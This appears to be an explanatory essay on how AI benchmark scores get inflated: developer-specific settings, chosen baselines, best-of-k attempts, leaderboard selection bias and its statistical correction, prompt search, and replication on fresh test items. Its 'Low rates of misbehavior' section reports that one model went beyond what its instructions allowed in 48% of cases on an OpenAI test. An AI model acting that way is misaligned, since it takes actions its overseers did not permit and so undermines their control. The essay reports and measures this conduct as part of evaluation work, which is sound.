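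On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the real part of the gain is very large. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups in which the ARC Prize Foundation tests models. In the standard setup, every model has the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer that preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and summarize long histories.

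*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. Other models show similar gaps.

| Model | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not specified | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not specified | 70.3% | 100% |

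The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which also explains the increase. At the time, the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match those it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's response that a single approach without developer-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

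Luck could not plausibly produce gaps this large for four models in a row. GPT-6 Astra also did better with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best standard result.

Some of the 99.9% may be luck, but much less than came from the adapter. The six adapted scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with a median of 98.4%. The "high" setting scored highest, while "max" scored 98.6%. Picking the best of the six added about 1.5 points to the typical result, compared with the roughly 37 points the adapter added to the best standard score.

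The 100% estimates how GPT-6.2 Astra performs on such games with its developer's memory features, which anyone can turn on. It is therefore not an exaggerated estimate of the 70.3%, which is the better number for comparing models through one interface. The setup also affects which model leads. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, as Faisal reports, but the table in ARC Prize's *Results* puts it at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

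### The baseline

A gain also depends on the baseline. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 92 points. TNW, which had also made this comparison, later pointed out that the 99.9% came from the adapted setup and the 7.8% from the standard one. With the standard setup for both, the gain is 55 points.

The adapted scores can also be compared, but only roughly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, 62 points below Astra. That score came from the public games, which seem easier, since Sol's standard score was 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games. The gap would probably be wider than 62 points if both models had played the same games. Astra's improvement was very large by either method, but even without any luck, the mixed comparison overstated the standard gain by 37 points.

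Choosing a low baseline score from many tries can also inflate a gain. In the earlier example of systems with a true score of 75%, the best of ten scores was about 3 points too high on average, and the worst would be about 3 points too low. Comparing one system's best score with an equally good system's worst would therefore show a gain of about 6 points on average.

Scores for a competitor's model can shift too. In OpenAI's announcement, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Those revisions could change Astra's lead by as much as 9.8 points even if Astra's own score stayed the same. OpenAI also raised a security score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made Astra's gain look smaller, but the higher score used a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell.

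### Which benchmarks a release reports

Developers usually test a model on more benchmarks than they announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks in launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analyzed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

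This is consistent with developers picking the benchmarks that made each model look good, but there are other explanations. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers couldn't have used them for earlier releases. A coding model and an image model also need different tests. And the study covers announcements, not model cards, which are longer technical documents where developers may report more results. Proving that developers chose benchmarks by score would require the scores they left out.

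Checking developers' reports against a fixed list of benchmarks makes omissions easier to see. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) looked for 19 benchmarks in the official material for each of four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. A missing benchmark could still mean either that the developer left out a bad score or that it never ran the test. Outsiders may have less information than before, since *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

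The individual scores developers report seem more trustworthy than their selection of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared developers' own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements. For seven models, including Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer's score was between 2.7 points lower and 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, and no difference exceeded one standard error. The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could easily miss a small inflation. It also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a larger gap for a Gemini model on MMLU, where Google had reported 71.8% and outside testers measured 65.22%.

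Reporting only the largest gains can mislead readers even when every score is accurate. Suppose a new model's true gains on 20 benchmarks average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer reports the five largest. Those five will average about 8 points. All five could hold up in a new test, because the differences between benchmarks are real, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model improved by 8 points in general. Taking a percentage off each score wouldn't fix this, since the reported scores are correct and readers are missing the other 15.

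Tests that the developer didn't choose are more useful here. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as the best available model in several fields. The model scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Its predecessor had the same score, although GPT-6 Astra improved substantially on some of Artificial Analysis's other measures.

### When the best try is the right quantity

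Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to fix a bug, and the project has automatic tests that show whether a fix works. The programmer can run the system four times and keep a fix that passes. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the four works is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. In general,

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For this programmer, 76% is the right number and 30% is too low. The same goes for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Someone who asks for medical advice can't tell which of four answers is correct, and should go by the 30%.

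Both systems in a comparison need the same number of attempts at each task. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) within four attempts. If the attempts at each task are independent, its average single-attempt success rate is between 70% and 99.2%. Comparing the 99.2% with another system's single-attempt score could therefore create a large false gain. A team can also inflate a four-attempt score by measuring it for ten prompts and reporting the highest result.

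Some products generate several answers and choose one before the user sees anything. Their scores should include that step if it works without the answer key. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game with a score below 80, using another model or a higher effort setting, and kept the higher score. That rule requires knowing the scores. A user might notice that the system hadn't finished a game and start again, but wouldn't know whether it had scored 79 or 81. If a system scores 100 on a game half the time and 0 otherwise, its average is 50, but rerunning each 0 once with an equally good system raises the reported average to 75. Zeng and colleagues state the rule openly, so readers can take it into account.

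The case for reporting the best try is even stronger in tests for dangerous abilities. These tests are meant to measure what a determined attacker could do with a model, and an attacker can try many prompts and tools and keep whatever works. If a model breaks into a computer system in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. Discounting the best result toward the average would understate the risk.

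The best result may understate what a model can do, because testers have limited time and may miss a setup that attackers later find. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, two ordinary settings nearly tripled the score, and a tester who used only the standard software would have missed the gain. Luck can still inflate the best setup's measured success rate, but testers can correct that by rerunning the setup on new tasks.

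Readers often can't tell how hard testers tried to get a model's best performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting standard called STREAM. The reports gave many details inconsistently, and the paper recommends that developers describe more fully how they tried to bring out a model's abilities. Repeated attempts matter less in biology than in hacking, because an attacker may need a laboratory to find out whether an answer is right.

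### Low rates of misbehavior

In tests of misbehavior, lower rates look better, so selecting the lowest of several results makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases and a developer runs ten independent tests with 50 cases each. Each test has an 8% chance of showing no misbehavior. There is a 55% chance that at least one of the ten shows none, and a developer who reported only that test would report a misbehavior rate of zero.

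*GPT-6 Astra* describes a new OpenAI test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra 0%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI picked this test from many because of the result, and luck probably doesn't explain the drop from 48% unless the test had very few cases. But even a single test that finds no misbehavior in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and one that finds none in 500 is compatible with a rate of about 0.6%. Reports sometimes omit the number of cases. Reuel and Hardy found that the technical document for Astra didn't give it for OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

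A reader worried about safety should therefore adjust a low rate upward if it was selected from many tests. That reader would learn more from the worst result across all the tests than from the best.

### A rule for deciding

How much to discount an AI result depends on what the number is meant to estimate and whether users can repeat the choice behind it. The best of ten runs needs a discount for luck, but a documented setting doesn't if it works as well for users as it did in the test. When a developer picks the best of several model variants, users get the winning variant, so only the part of its score that came from luck should be subtracted.

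Whether a score from several attempts is inflated can depend on what the reader needs it for. A security team preparing for attackers who can try again should use Astra's 99.2% within four attempts without discounting it. A company that plans to run the model once, with no way to check the answer, needs the single-attempt rate.

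## How large the inflation of AI scores is and how to correct it

Researchers can use the item-by-item results behind a leaderboard to estimate how much of the top score is luck. Xu and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, with seven benchmarks above 1 point. These estimates cover only selection among the systems on the public leaderboard, so the top score may be inflated by more if its developer picked the entry from several private variants.

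### Inflation beyond first place

Xu and colleagues define a bias for every rank, not just the first:

bias at rank k = expected value of (observed score − true score) for whichever system lands at rank k.

A system's true score is its average over the whole pool of possible items. Among equally good systems, scores near the top of the ranking are too high and scores near the bottom are too low.

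The biases partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated bias is 0.90 points for the two tied leaders and 0.63 points for the three systems tied for fifth place, which scored 2.4 points lower. Correcting all the scores shrinks the lead by 11%, to 2.13 points. Correcting only the leaders' scores would shrink it too much, by 38%.

### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark holds

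If researchers could write new sets of 500 tasks over and over, they could measure the bias directly. Instead, Xu and colleagues draw repeatedly from the tasks that exist. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the steps are:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, returning each one after drawing it so that it can come up again. Keep every system's result on each drawn task.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on this draw.
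3. Take the system in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier and make the bias look larger than it is on 500.

The score on all 500 tasks stands in for the true score, and the draw for a noisy benchmark. Repeating step 3 for second place, third place and so on gives the bias at every rank.

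The standard version of this technique, the bootstrap, would draw 500 tasks each time. That works badly for near ties. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one is 2 points ahead by luck. In draws of 500 tasks, the lucky system would keep winning as though its lead were real, and the estimated bias would come out too low. Smaller draws contain more noise, so an accidental lead has less influence on who wins. (The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)

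Very small draws make the correction too large, because they also obscure real leads. In a simulation with two systems 10 points apart, the better one almost always won and the true bias was only 0.008 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points with draws of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with draws of 41. When the two systems were half a point apart, the worse one won 43% of the time and the bias was about 1.25 points. The correction removed all but 0.22 points of it.

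### SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks

The SWE-bench Verified results come from February 2026. Both leaders were agents built on Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer models have since overtaken. The table compares this leaderboard with seven of the others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected | Reduction, points | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.90 | 13 |
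| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 3.86 | 19 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.09 | 2 |

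The two largest reductions are on benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the leader's margin also matters. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same number of tasks and systems, yet the reduction is 12 times as large for Retail. The Retail leader had close rivals, while the Telecom leader was far enough ahead that it would almost certainly have won with different tasks too.

The number of systems is an even poorer guide to the size of the inflation. If 173 equally good systems had each answered a separate set of 500 tasks, the best score would have been about 4.9 points too high on average. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is less than a fifth of that, because most of the 173 systems were too weak to compete for first place and all of them attempted the same tasks.

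Xu and colleagues also used the draws to see how stable the ranking was. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place system in 26.4%. Each leader's rank interval, which covers at least 80% of the draws, ran from first to sixth place. Thirteen systems formed the top tier, a group of neighboring systems whose intervals all share at least one rank.

The size of the tier depends heavily on how the researchers define it. It grows to 24 systems with 95% intervals instead of 80%, and shrinks to four if tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together. The bias changes much less. For first place alone, before averaging over the tie, it is 1.12 points by the main method and 1.16 under the same assumption about tasks.

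Xu and colleagues counted 13 new records on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. The median gain over the previous record was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and seven gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven were not necessarily luck. Each previous record was probably too high as well, so part of the inflation cancels. The 0.9-point estimate is also for the leaderboard of February 2026, which had more entries than each record holder faced.

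A better test of a single increase looks at how often the old and new leaders disagreed. When two systems answer the same items and their scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about

√(share of items that only one of them gets right ÷ number of items).

If two systems disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 points, so an increase of 0.8 points is about half a standard error. Most of the records could have been real improvements, but 500 tasks were too few to confirm improvements that small.

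### How well the correction works

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranked the systems on one half, and checked the winner's score on the other. Over 200 splits, the winner's average score was lower on the second half for all 14 benchmarks, by 2.38 points on average. Applying the correction, calculated from the first half alone, reduced the average error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points.

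The 2.38-point figure overstates the bias for a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about √2. Dividing by √2 gives 1.7 points. The correction's accuracy varied. In the instruction-following test, where each half had 25 tasks, the winners' scores fell by 7.8 points, but the correction was only 4.6 points. On Tau2 Airline, the correction was 1.6 points too large.

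In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the true scores were known, so methods could be compared. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average.

| Method | Average error left, points | Typical error in one winner's score, points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Drawing fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Splitting the tasks in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |
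| Shrinkage fitted to all 173 systems | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Drawing fewer tasks removed 85% of the bias but only about a fifth of the typical error. The remaining error is ordinary noise, which makes some winners' scores too high and others too low. A corrected score of 78.3% is therefore less biased than the uncorrected 79.2%, but hardly more precise.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a larger pool, which can matter a lot on a small benchmark. Tau2 Telecom's tasks fall into three categories, and allowing tasks in the same category to be easy or hard together raises its reduction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though three categories are too few for a reliable estimate. The theory behind the correction also assumes that systems are either exactly tied or clearly separated, which real systems are not. The method takes each system's recorded answers as given, so it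 doesn't account for how scores would vary if the system were run again. It also doesn't account for contamination or for developers adjusting their systems after seeing earlier results.

The same work gives a rule for how large a benchmark should be. The bias of the top score falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many:

tasks needed = (c ÷ acceptable bias)².

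For SWE-bench Verified, c is about 25 points. It takes 631 tasks to keep the bias to 1 point, about 2,500 to keep it to 0.5 points, and about 63,000 to keep it to 0.1 points. These figures hold only for the same systems and kind of tasks. If more systems have similar scores near the top, c goes up.

### The best prompt and the procedure that found it

Developers can also use benchmark items to search for a better prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning prompt's score from the expected performance of the search procedure. The latter is the average score the developer would get on new items by rerunning the search with the same budget and using whichever prompt it returned. The two are the same if the developer does no search and fixes the prompt before seeing any items.

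The SIREN method starts once the search has produced a shortlist of prompts. It requires items that the search did not use.

1. Split the items at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Score each prompt on the scoring half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

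Within each split, an item contributes to either the weights or the reported score, not both. The method spreads weight over several prompts because choosing a single winner makes it hard to state the uncertainty when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations of near-ties, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time with a single winner, compared with 94% to 96% of the time with weights.

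Zhang and colleagues tested this on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 small open models, four search budgets and two search methods (random search and DSPy, an automatic prompt-writing tool). These combinations gave 176 cases, each with a shortlist of six or ten prompts and more than 1,000 evaluation questions. They compared the winning prompt's score with a reference value for the weighted average.

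| Subject and search method | Winner's score minus reference, points | SIREN minus reference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | −0.20 |

The first column of numbers mostly reflects real differences between prompts rather than inflation. The weights in these experiments are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 32% gets only about 12% more weight than one that scores 21%, so the winner is being compared with a reference close to the average of the shortlist.

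For example, with the smallest budget for random search in mathematics, the best prompt for the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4%, compared with a reference of 21.3%. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, again with ten splits. That gave 32.3%, so almost none of the 11-point gap was luck. Across all the experiments, this estimate was on average 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's original score. Not all of that difference is luck, because using only half the questions to choose sometimes leads to a worse prompt.

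The winner's score differed from its own target on fresh data by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN differed from its own by 0.24. Each method also correctly indicated whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. When measured against the shared reference, the winner's score had been right in only 109 cases.

The winner's score is therefore the better guide for someone who will use that prompt on similar questions. Someone who plans to repeat the search on other tasks needs the expected performance of the search procedure. SIREN only partly provides this because it treats the shortlist as fixed, while a new search might find different prompts.

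### Corrections that miss real gains

A developer could test whether the best variant beats the others, using a correction for multiple comparisons such as Bonferroni, instead of estimating the inflation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated such tests on benchmarks with fewer than 100 items while developing evalstats, a package that chooses statistical methods automatically. These corrections are too strict when systems answer the same items, because the systems' results are strongly related.

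One of the paper's examples compares eight models with five prompts each. The 40 combinations form 780 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction would require a difference of about 4.0 standard errors. A true difference of 3 standard errors would pass that threshold only 16% of the time, compared with 85% in a single test with the usual threshold. The correction prevents false discoveries but misses most real differences of that size.

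Arawjo recommends two alternatives. The first is Shaffer's procedure. If systems A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so once one difference among three systems is significant, at most one of the other two pairs can be truly tied. Shaffer's procedure therefore tests both pairs at a p-value limit of 5%, whereas Holm's correction would test the next one at 2.5%. The second is the Romano–Wolf procedure, which Arawjo recommends only with 30 or more items. It resamples the results to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by luck. If the systems nearly always succeed and fail on the same items, hundreds of comparisons may need only as much correction as a few independent ones.

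Neither procedure can make up for a very small benchmark. With 50 items and two systems that disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points. A real gain of 3 points would pass a single uncorrected test only about 10% of the time.

The simulations are also a reason to be cautious about the tiers on the smallest leaderboards. With fewer than 100 items, bootstrap confidence intervals were nearly always too narrow. Xu and colleagues use a related technique for their rank intervals, and two of their benchmarks have 50 tasks. Arawjo did not test that technique, but the intervals it produces could well be too narrow too.

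Corrections for luck also do not remove bias in the grader. An AI model grades the answers on WildBench, so the reduction of 0.09 points corrects only for luck in the choice of prompts. High agreement with human graders does not rule out such bias. On rating scales, Arawjo found that for most measures of agreement, false discoveries were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect.

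### A discount for the best of ten variants

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a system, each on its own 500 items, and reports the best. The variants' true scores average 75%. A single score then has a standard error of 1.94 points, and the noise variance is the square of that, or 3.75. The shrinkage formula from finance divides the winner's lead over the average variant into a real part and luck:

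share due to luck = noise variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance).

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the share is 3.75 ÷ 4.75, or 79%. If it is 4 points, the share is 3.75 ÷ 19.75, or 19%. The table gives the same results in points, assuming that true scores and noise both follow bell curves.

| Standard deviation of true scores, points | Winner's expected lead over the average, points | Part due to luck, points | Share due to luck |
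|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 79% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 48% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 19% |

The discount applies only to the winner's lead over the average variant. In the second row, where the average variant scores 75%, the winner would score about 78.4%, and the best estimate of its true score would be 75.7%. The 79% discount applies to the gain that the developer reports only if the earlier system also scored 75%. If the earlier system scored 70%, the reported gain is 8.4 points and luck accounts for about a third of it. If it scored 60%, luck accounts for about a seventh. The luck is 2.7 points in every case, so it makes more sense to state this discount in points than as a percentage.

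A simulation by Zhang and colleagues supports the first row. They tested ten variants with the same true score of about 60% on the same 500 items, and the best score was 3.1 points too high on average. The best of three was 1.5 points too high. A developer that tries ten variants therefore appears to lead a competitor that tries three equally good ones by 1.6 points on average. The first developer came out ahead in 76% of the simulations, as expected, since each of the 13 variants is equally likely to have the highest score and ten of them belong to that developer.

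Developers normally test all their variants on the same items, so only the errors specific to each variant contribute to the inflation from choosing the best one. The noise variance in the formula therefore has to be multiplied by 1 minus the correlation between the variants' errors.

| Standard deviation of true scores, points | Share due to luck, separate items | Same items, correlation 0.5 | Same items, correlation 0.9 |
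|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 65% | 27% |
| 2 | 48% | 32% | 9% |
| 4 | 19% | 10% | 2% |

A developer can estimate the noise from how often the variants disagree. If two typical variants disagree on 10% of 500 items, the noise variance is 0.10 ÷ (2 × 500), which equals 1.0 in squared points. Suppose the ten observed scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a variance of 2.25. Noise would account for 1.0 of that, so the share due to luck would be 44%. But ten scores are too few to estimate the true spread precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 1.07 to 7.5, so the share due to luck could be anywhere from 13% to 94%. The winner's lead in this example would be about 2.3 points, of which between 0.3 and 2.2 points could be due to luck.

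The spread also has to be estimated from variants that had a chance of winning. Xu and colleagues fitted shrinkage to all 173 systems in their simulation, and it removed only 22% of the winner's bias. Including a leaderboard's weakest systems makes the true spread look very wide, so the formula counts nearly all of the leader's advantage as real quality, even when its closest rivals are just as good.

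### When the number of tries is unknown

An outsider usually sees the winning score and an earlier score, but not the number of variants, their average or their spread. The outsider can still put an upper limit on the luck in the winning score, because it can't be greater than the luck of the luckiest variant. The winner's luck reaches that limit when all the variants are equally good.

| Variants tried | Ceiling on average luck, separate items | Ceiling, same items with 10% disagreement |
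|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |

These figures again assume 500 items and a true score of 75%, with shared items and 10% disagreement between variants. A gain of 10 points over a system with a reliable score is mostly real even if the developer tried 1,000 variants. Luck would add 4 points on average only with roughly 20,000 equally good variants. A gain of half a point could come from trying just two variants. A gain of 2 points is harder to judge, because ten variants would be too few to explain it on average and 100 would be more than enough.

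These cases would be easier to judge if developers reported how many variants they tried, as Yang and Chen suggest, along with all the scores and how often the variants disagreed. The ceiling would still not hold if the developer had built each variant in response to the previous results. A change that happened to help on those 500 items would then carry over into every later variant, so luck could accumulate across tries.

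## Whether AI gains hold up on new test items

Finance researchers can check a predictor against returns that arrive after the original study. AI researchers can make a similar check without waiting years by using fresh items, which are new test items drawn to the same specification as a benchmark. In two large studies from 2019, systems kept almost all of their gains over other systems, even where every score fell. Studies of language models are less reassuring, because some leads have shrunk or reversed on fresh items, often for unclear reasons.

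### How repeated feedback can mislead

Most developers test a system, change it based on the score and test it again, so the limits on luck in the previous section may not hold for them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, warned that people who do this may overfit to the test items. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), the problem is that ordinary confidence intervals assume a system is independent of the items that test it, which is no longer true once earlier scores have shaped the system.

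Feedback from test scores can inflate a result much more than picking the best try does, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 51.6%, so choosing it inflates the result by 1.6 points. If the contestant instead keeps every set that scored above 50% and answers each question the way most of those sets did, the combined answers will score about 57%. Each of those sets matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On new questions, the score would drop back to about 50%.

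*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws the same distinction between models designed before any scores are seen and models designed with knowledge of earlier scores. In the first case, luck inflates the best score by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. In the second, the inflation can grow with the square root of the number of models.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Blum and Hardt proposed a less drastic remedy, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The contestant with the random answers would learn almost nothing from it. But the leaderboard's mathematical guarantee is fairly weak. Halving the guaranteed error takes eight times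 as many test items, or just under six times as many with the improved version in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. For a system that nobody has adapted to the test, it takes four times as many.

### The rebuilt image benchmarks

In theory, years of competition on the same test items could have produced gains that would mostly disappear on new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked whether this had happened with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years.

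They repeated the process that had created each test set. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to the same website, Flickr, around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those showing a given kind of object. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers labeled the images themselves, following the original instructions. This produced 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then tested a wide range of old and new systems on both the original and new images.

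| Benchmark | System | Original images | New images | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | the best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every system did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With 10,000 images, chance would move a score by only about 1 point in either direction. When an answer counts as correct if the right label is among a system's top five guesses, the best ImageNet system's drop was equal to about five years of progress.

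The gains held up on the new images, however. On CIFAR-10, the best system's lead over the early network grew from 9.9 points on the original images to 18 on the new ones. Across all the systems, each point of improvement on the original images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. If the newer systems had merely adapted to the original images, both figures would be below 1.

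The best CIFAR-10 system scored 98.4% on the original test, which left little room for a larger lead. Harder images left more room, so a larger lead on them doesn't mean that the true gains were larger than reported. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a system's skill and an image's difficulty. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, a lead should stay the same size once the scores are converted into positions on a bell curve. On this scale, the CIFAR-10 lead in the table hardly changed (0.94 before and after), and the ImageNet lead shrank slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74.

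A very small lead could still disappear. The top ImageNet system originally led the fourth-place system by 0.4 points. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the fourth-place system moved up to first. The slope of 1.11 describes systems that differ by tens of points, so it isn't evidence that a record set by half a point will hold.

Recht and colleagues believe that scores fell mainly because the new images were harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photos, all with correct labels. The versions differed in the share of workers who had picked each image as an example of its class. When that share matched the original test as closely as possible, scores fell by 11.8 points on average. With only images that at least 70% of the workers had picked, scores fell by 3.2 points, and with the images picked most often, they rose by 2.1. This seemingly minor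 choice therefore moved the average score by about 14 points. "Harder" here means harder for the systems, since people did not find the harder CIFAR-10 images noticeably more difficult.

The study can't rule out that reuse inflated every system's score by the same amount. All the scores would then drop on new images, but the gains would stay the same. Harder images would have much the same effect.

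### Thousands of entries against one test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It randomly divides each competition's test items into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Because the division is random, neither part should be harder, so lower scores on the private part are probably due to adaptation to the public part.

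In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. Each had at least 1,000 entries, and the most popular had over 35,000. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that measured plain accuracy. Apart from five outliers, the average difference between the two scores was within about 2 points in either direction and centered on zero. Even in the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the typical effect was less than 1 point.

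The outliers had obvious flaws. One competition didn't properly randomize the division of its test items, another had only 90 public test items, and a third took all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting elsewhere, since the differences were larger than random division alone would produce, especially among the top entries. But some of these test sets had hundreds of thousands of items, so even a trivial difference could be statistically significant.

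The Kaggle study suggests at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has 500, so its scores are about 4.5 times as noisy as scores on 10,000 items at the same accuracy. The Kaggle results are good evidence that people can reuse a large test set heavily without much harm, but they provide little evidence about a test with only 500 items.

### Why reuse did so little harm

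These results surprised many researchers, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes them as surprising. Part of the explanation is that the theory covers the worst case. The contestant who combined random answers was trying to exploit noise, whereas most researchers try changes they expect to help on new data too.

Researchers may also act as though they were using Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, building only on systems that clearly beat the record and ignoring small fluctuations. Much of the noise would then never influence the next design. Recht and colleagues mention this possibility and also suggest that the systems people build may be so alike that few stand out by luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this second explanation. For the same reason, the best of ten variants has a less inflated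 score when the variants' errors are correlated. Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little reason to prefer either explanation, although many of the CIFAR-10 systems made the same mistakes.

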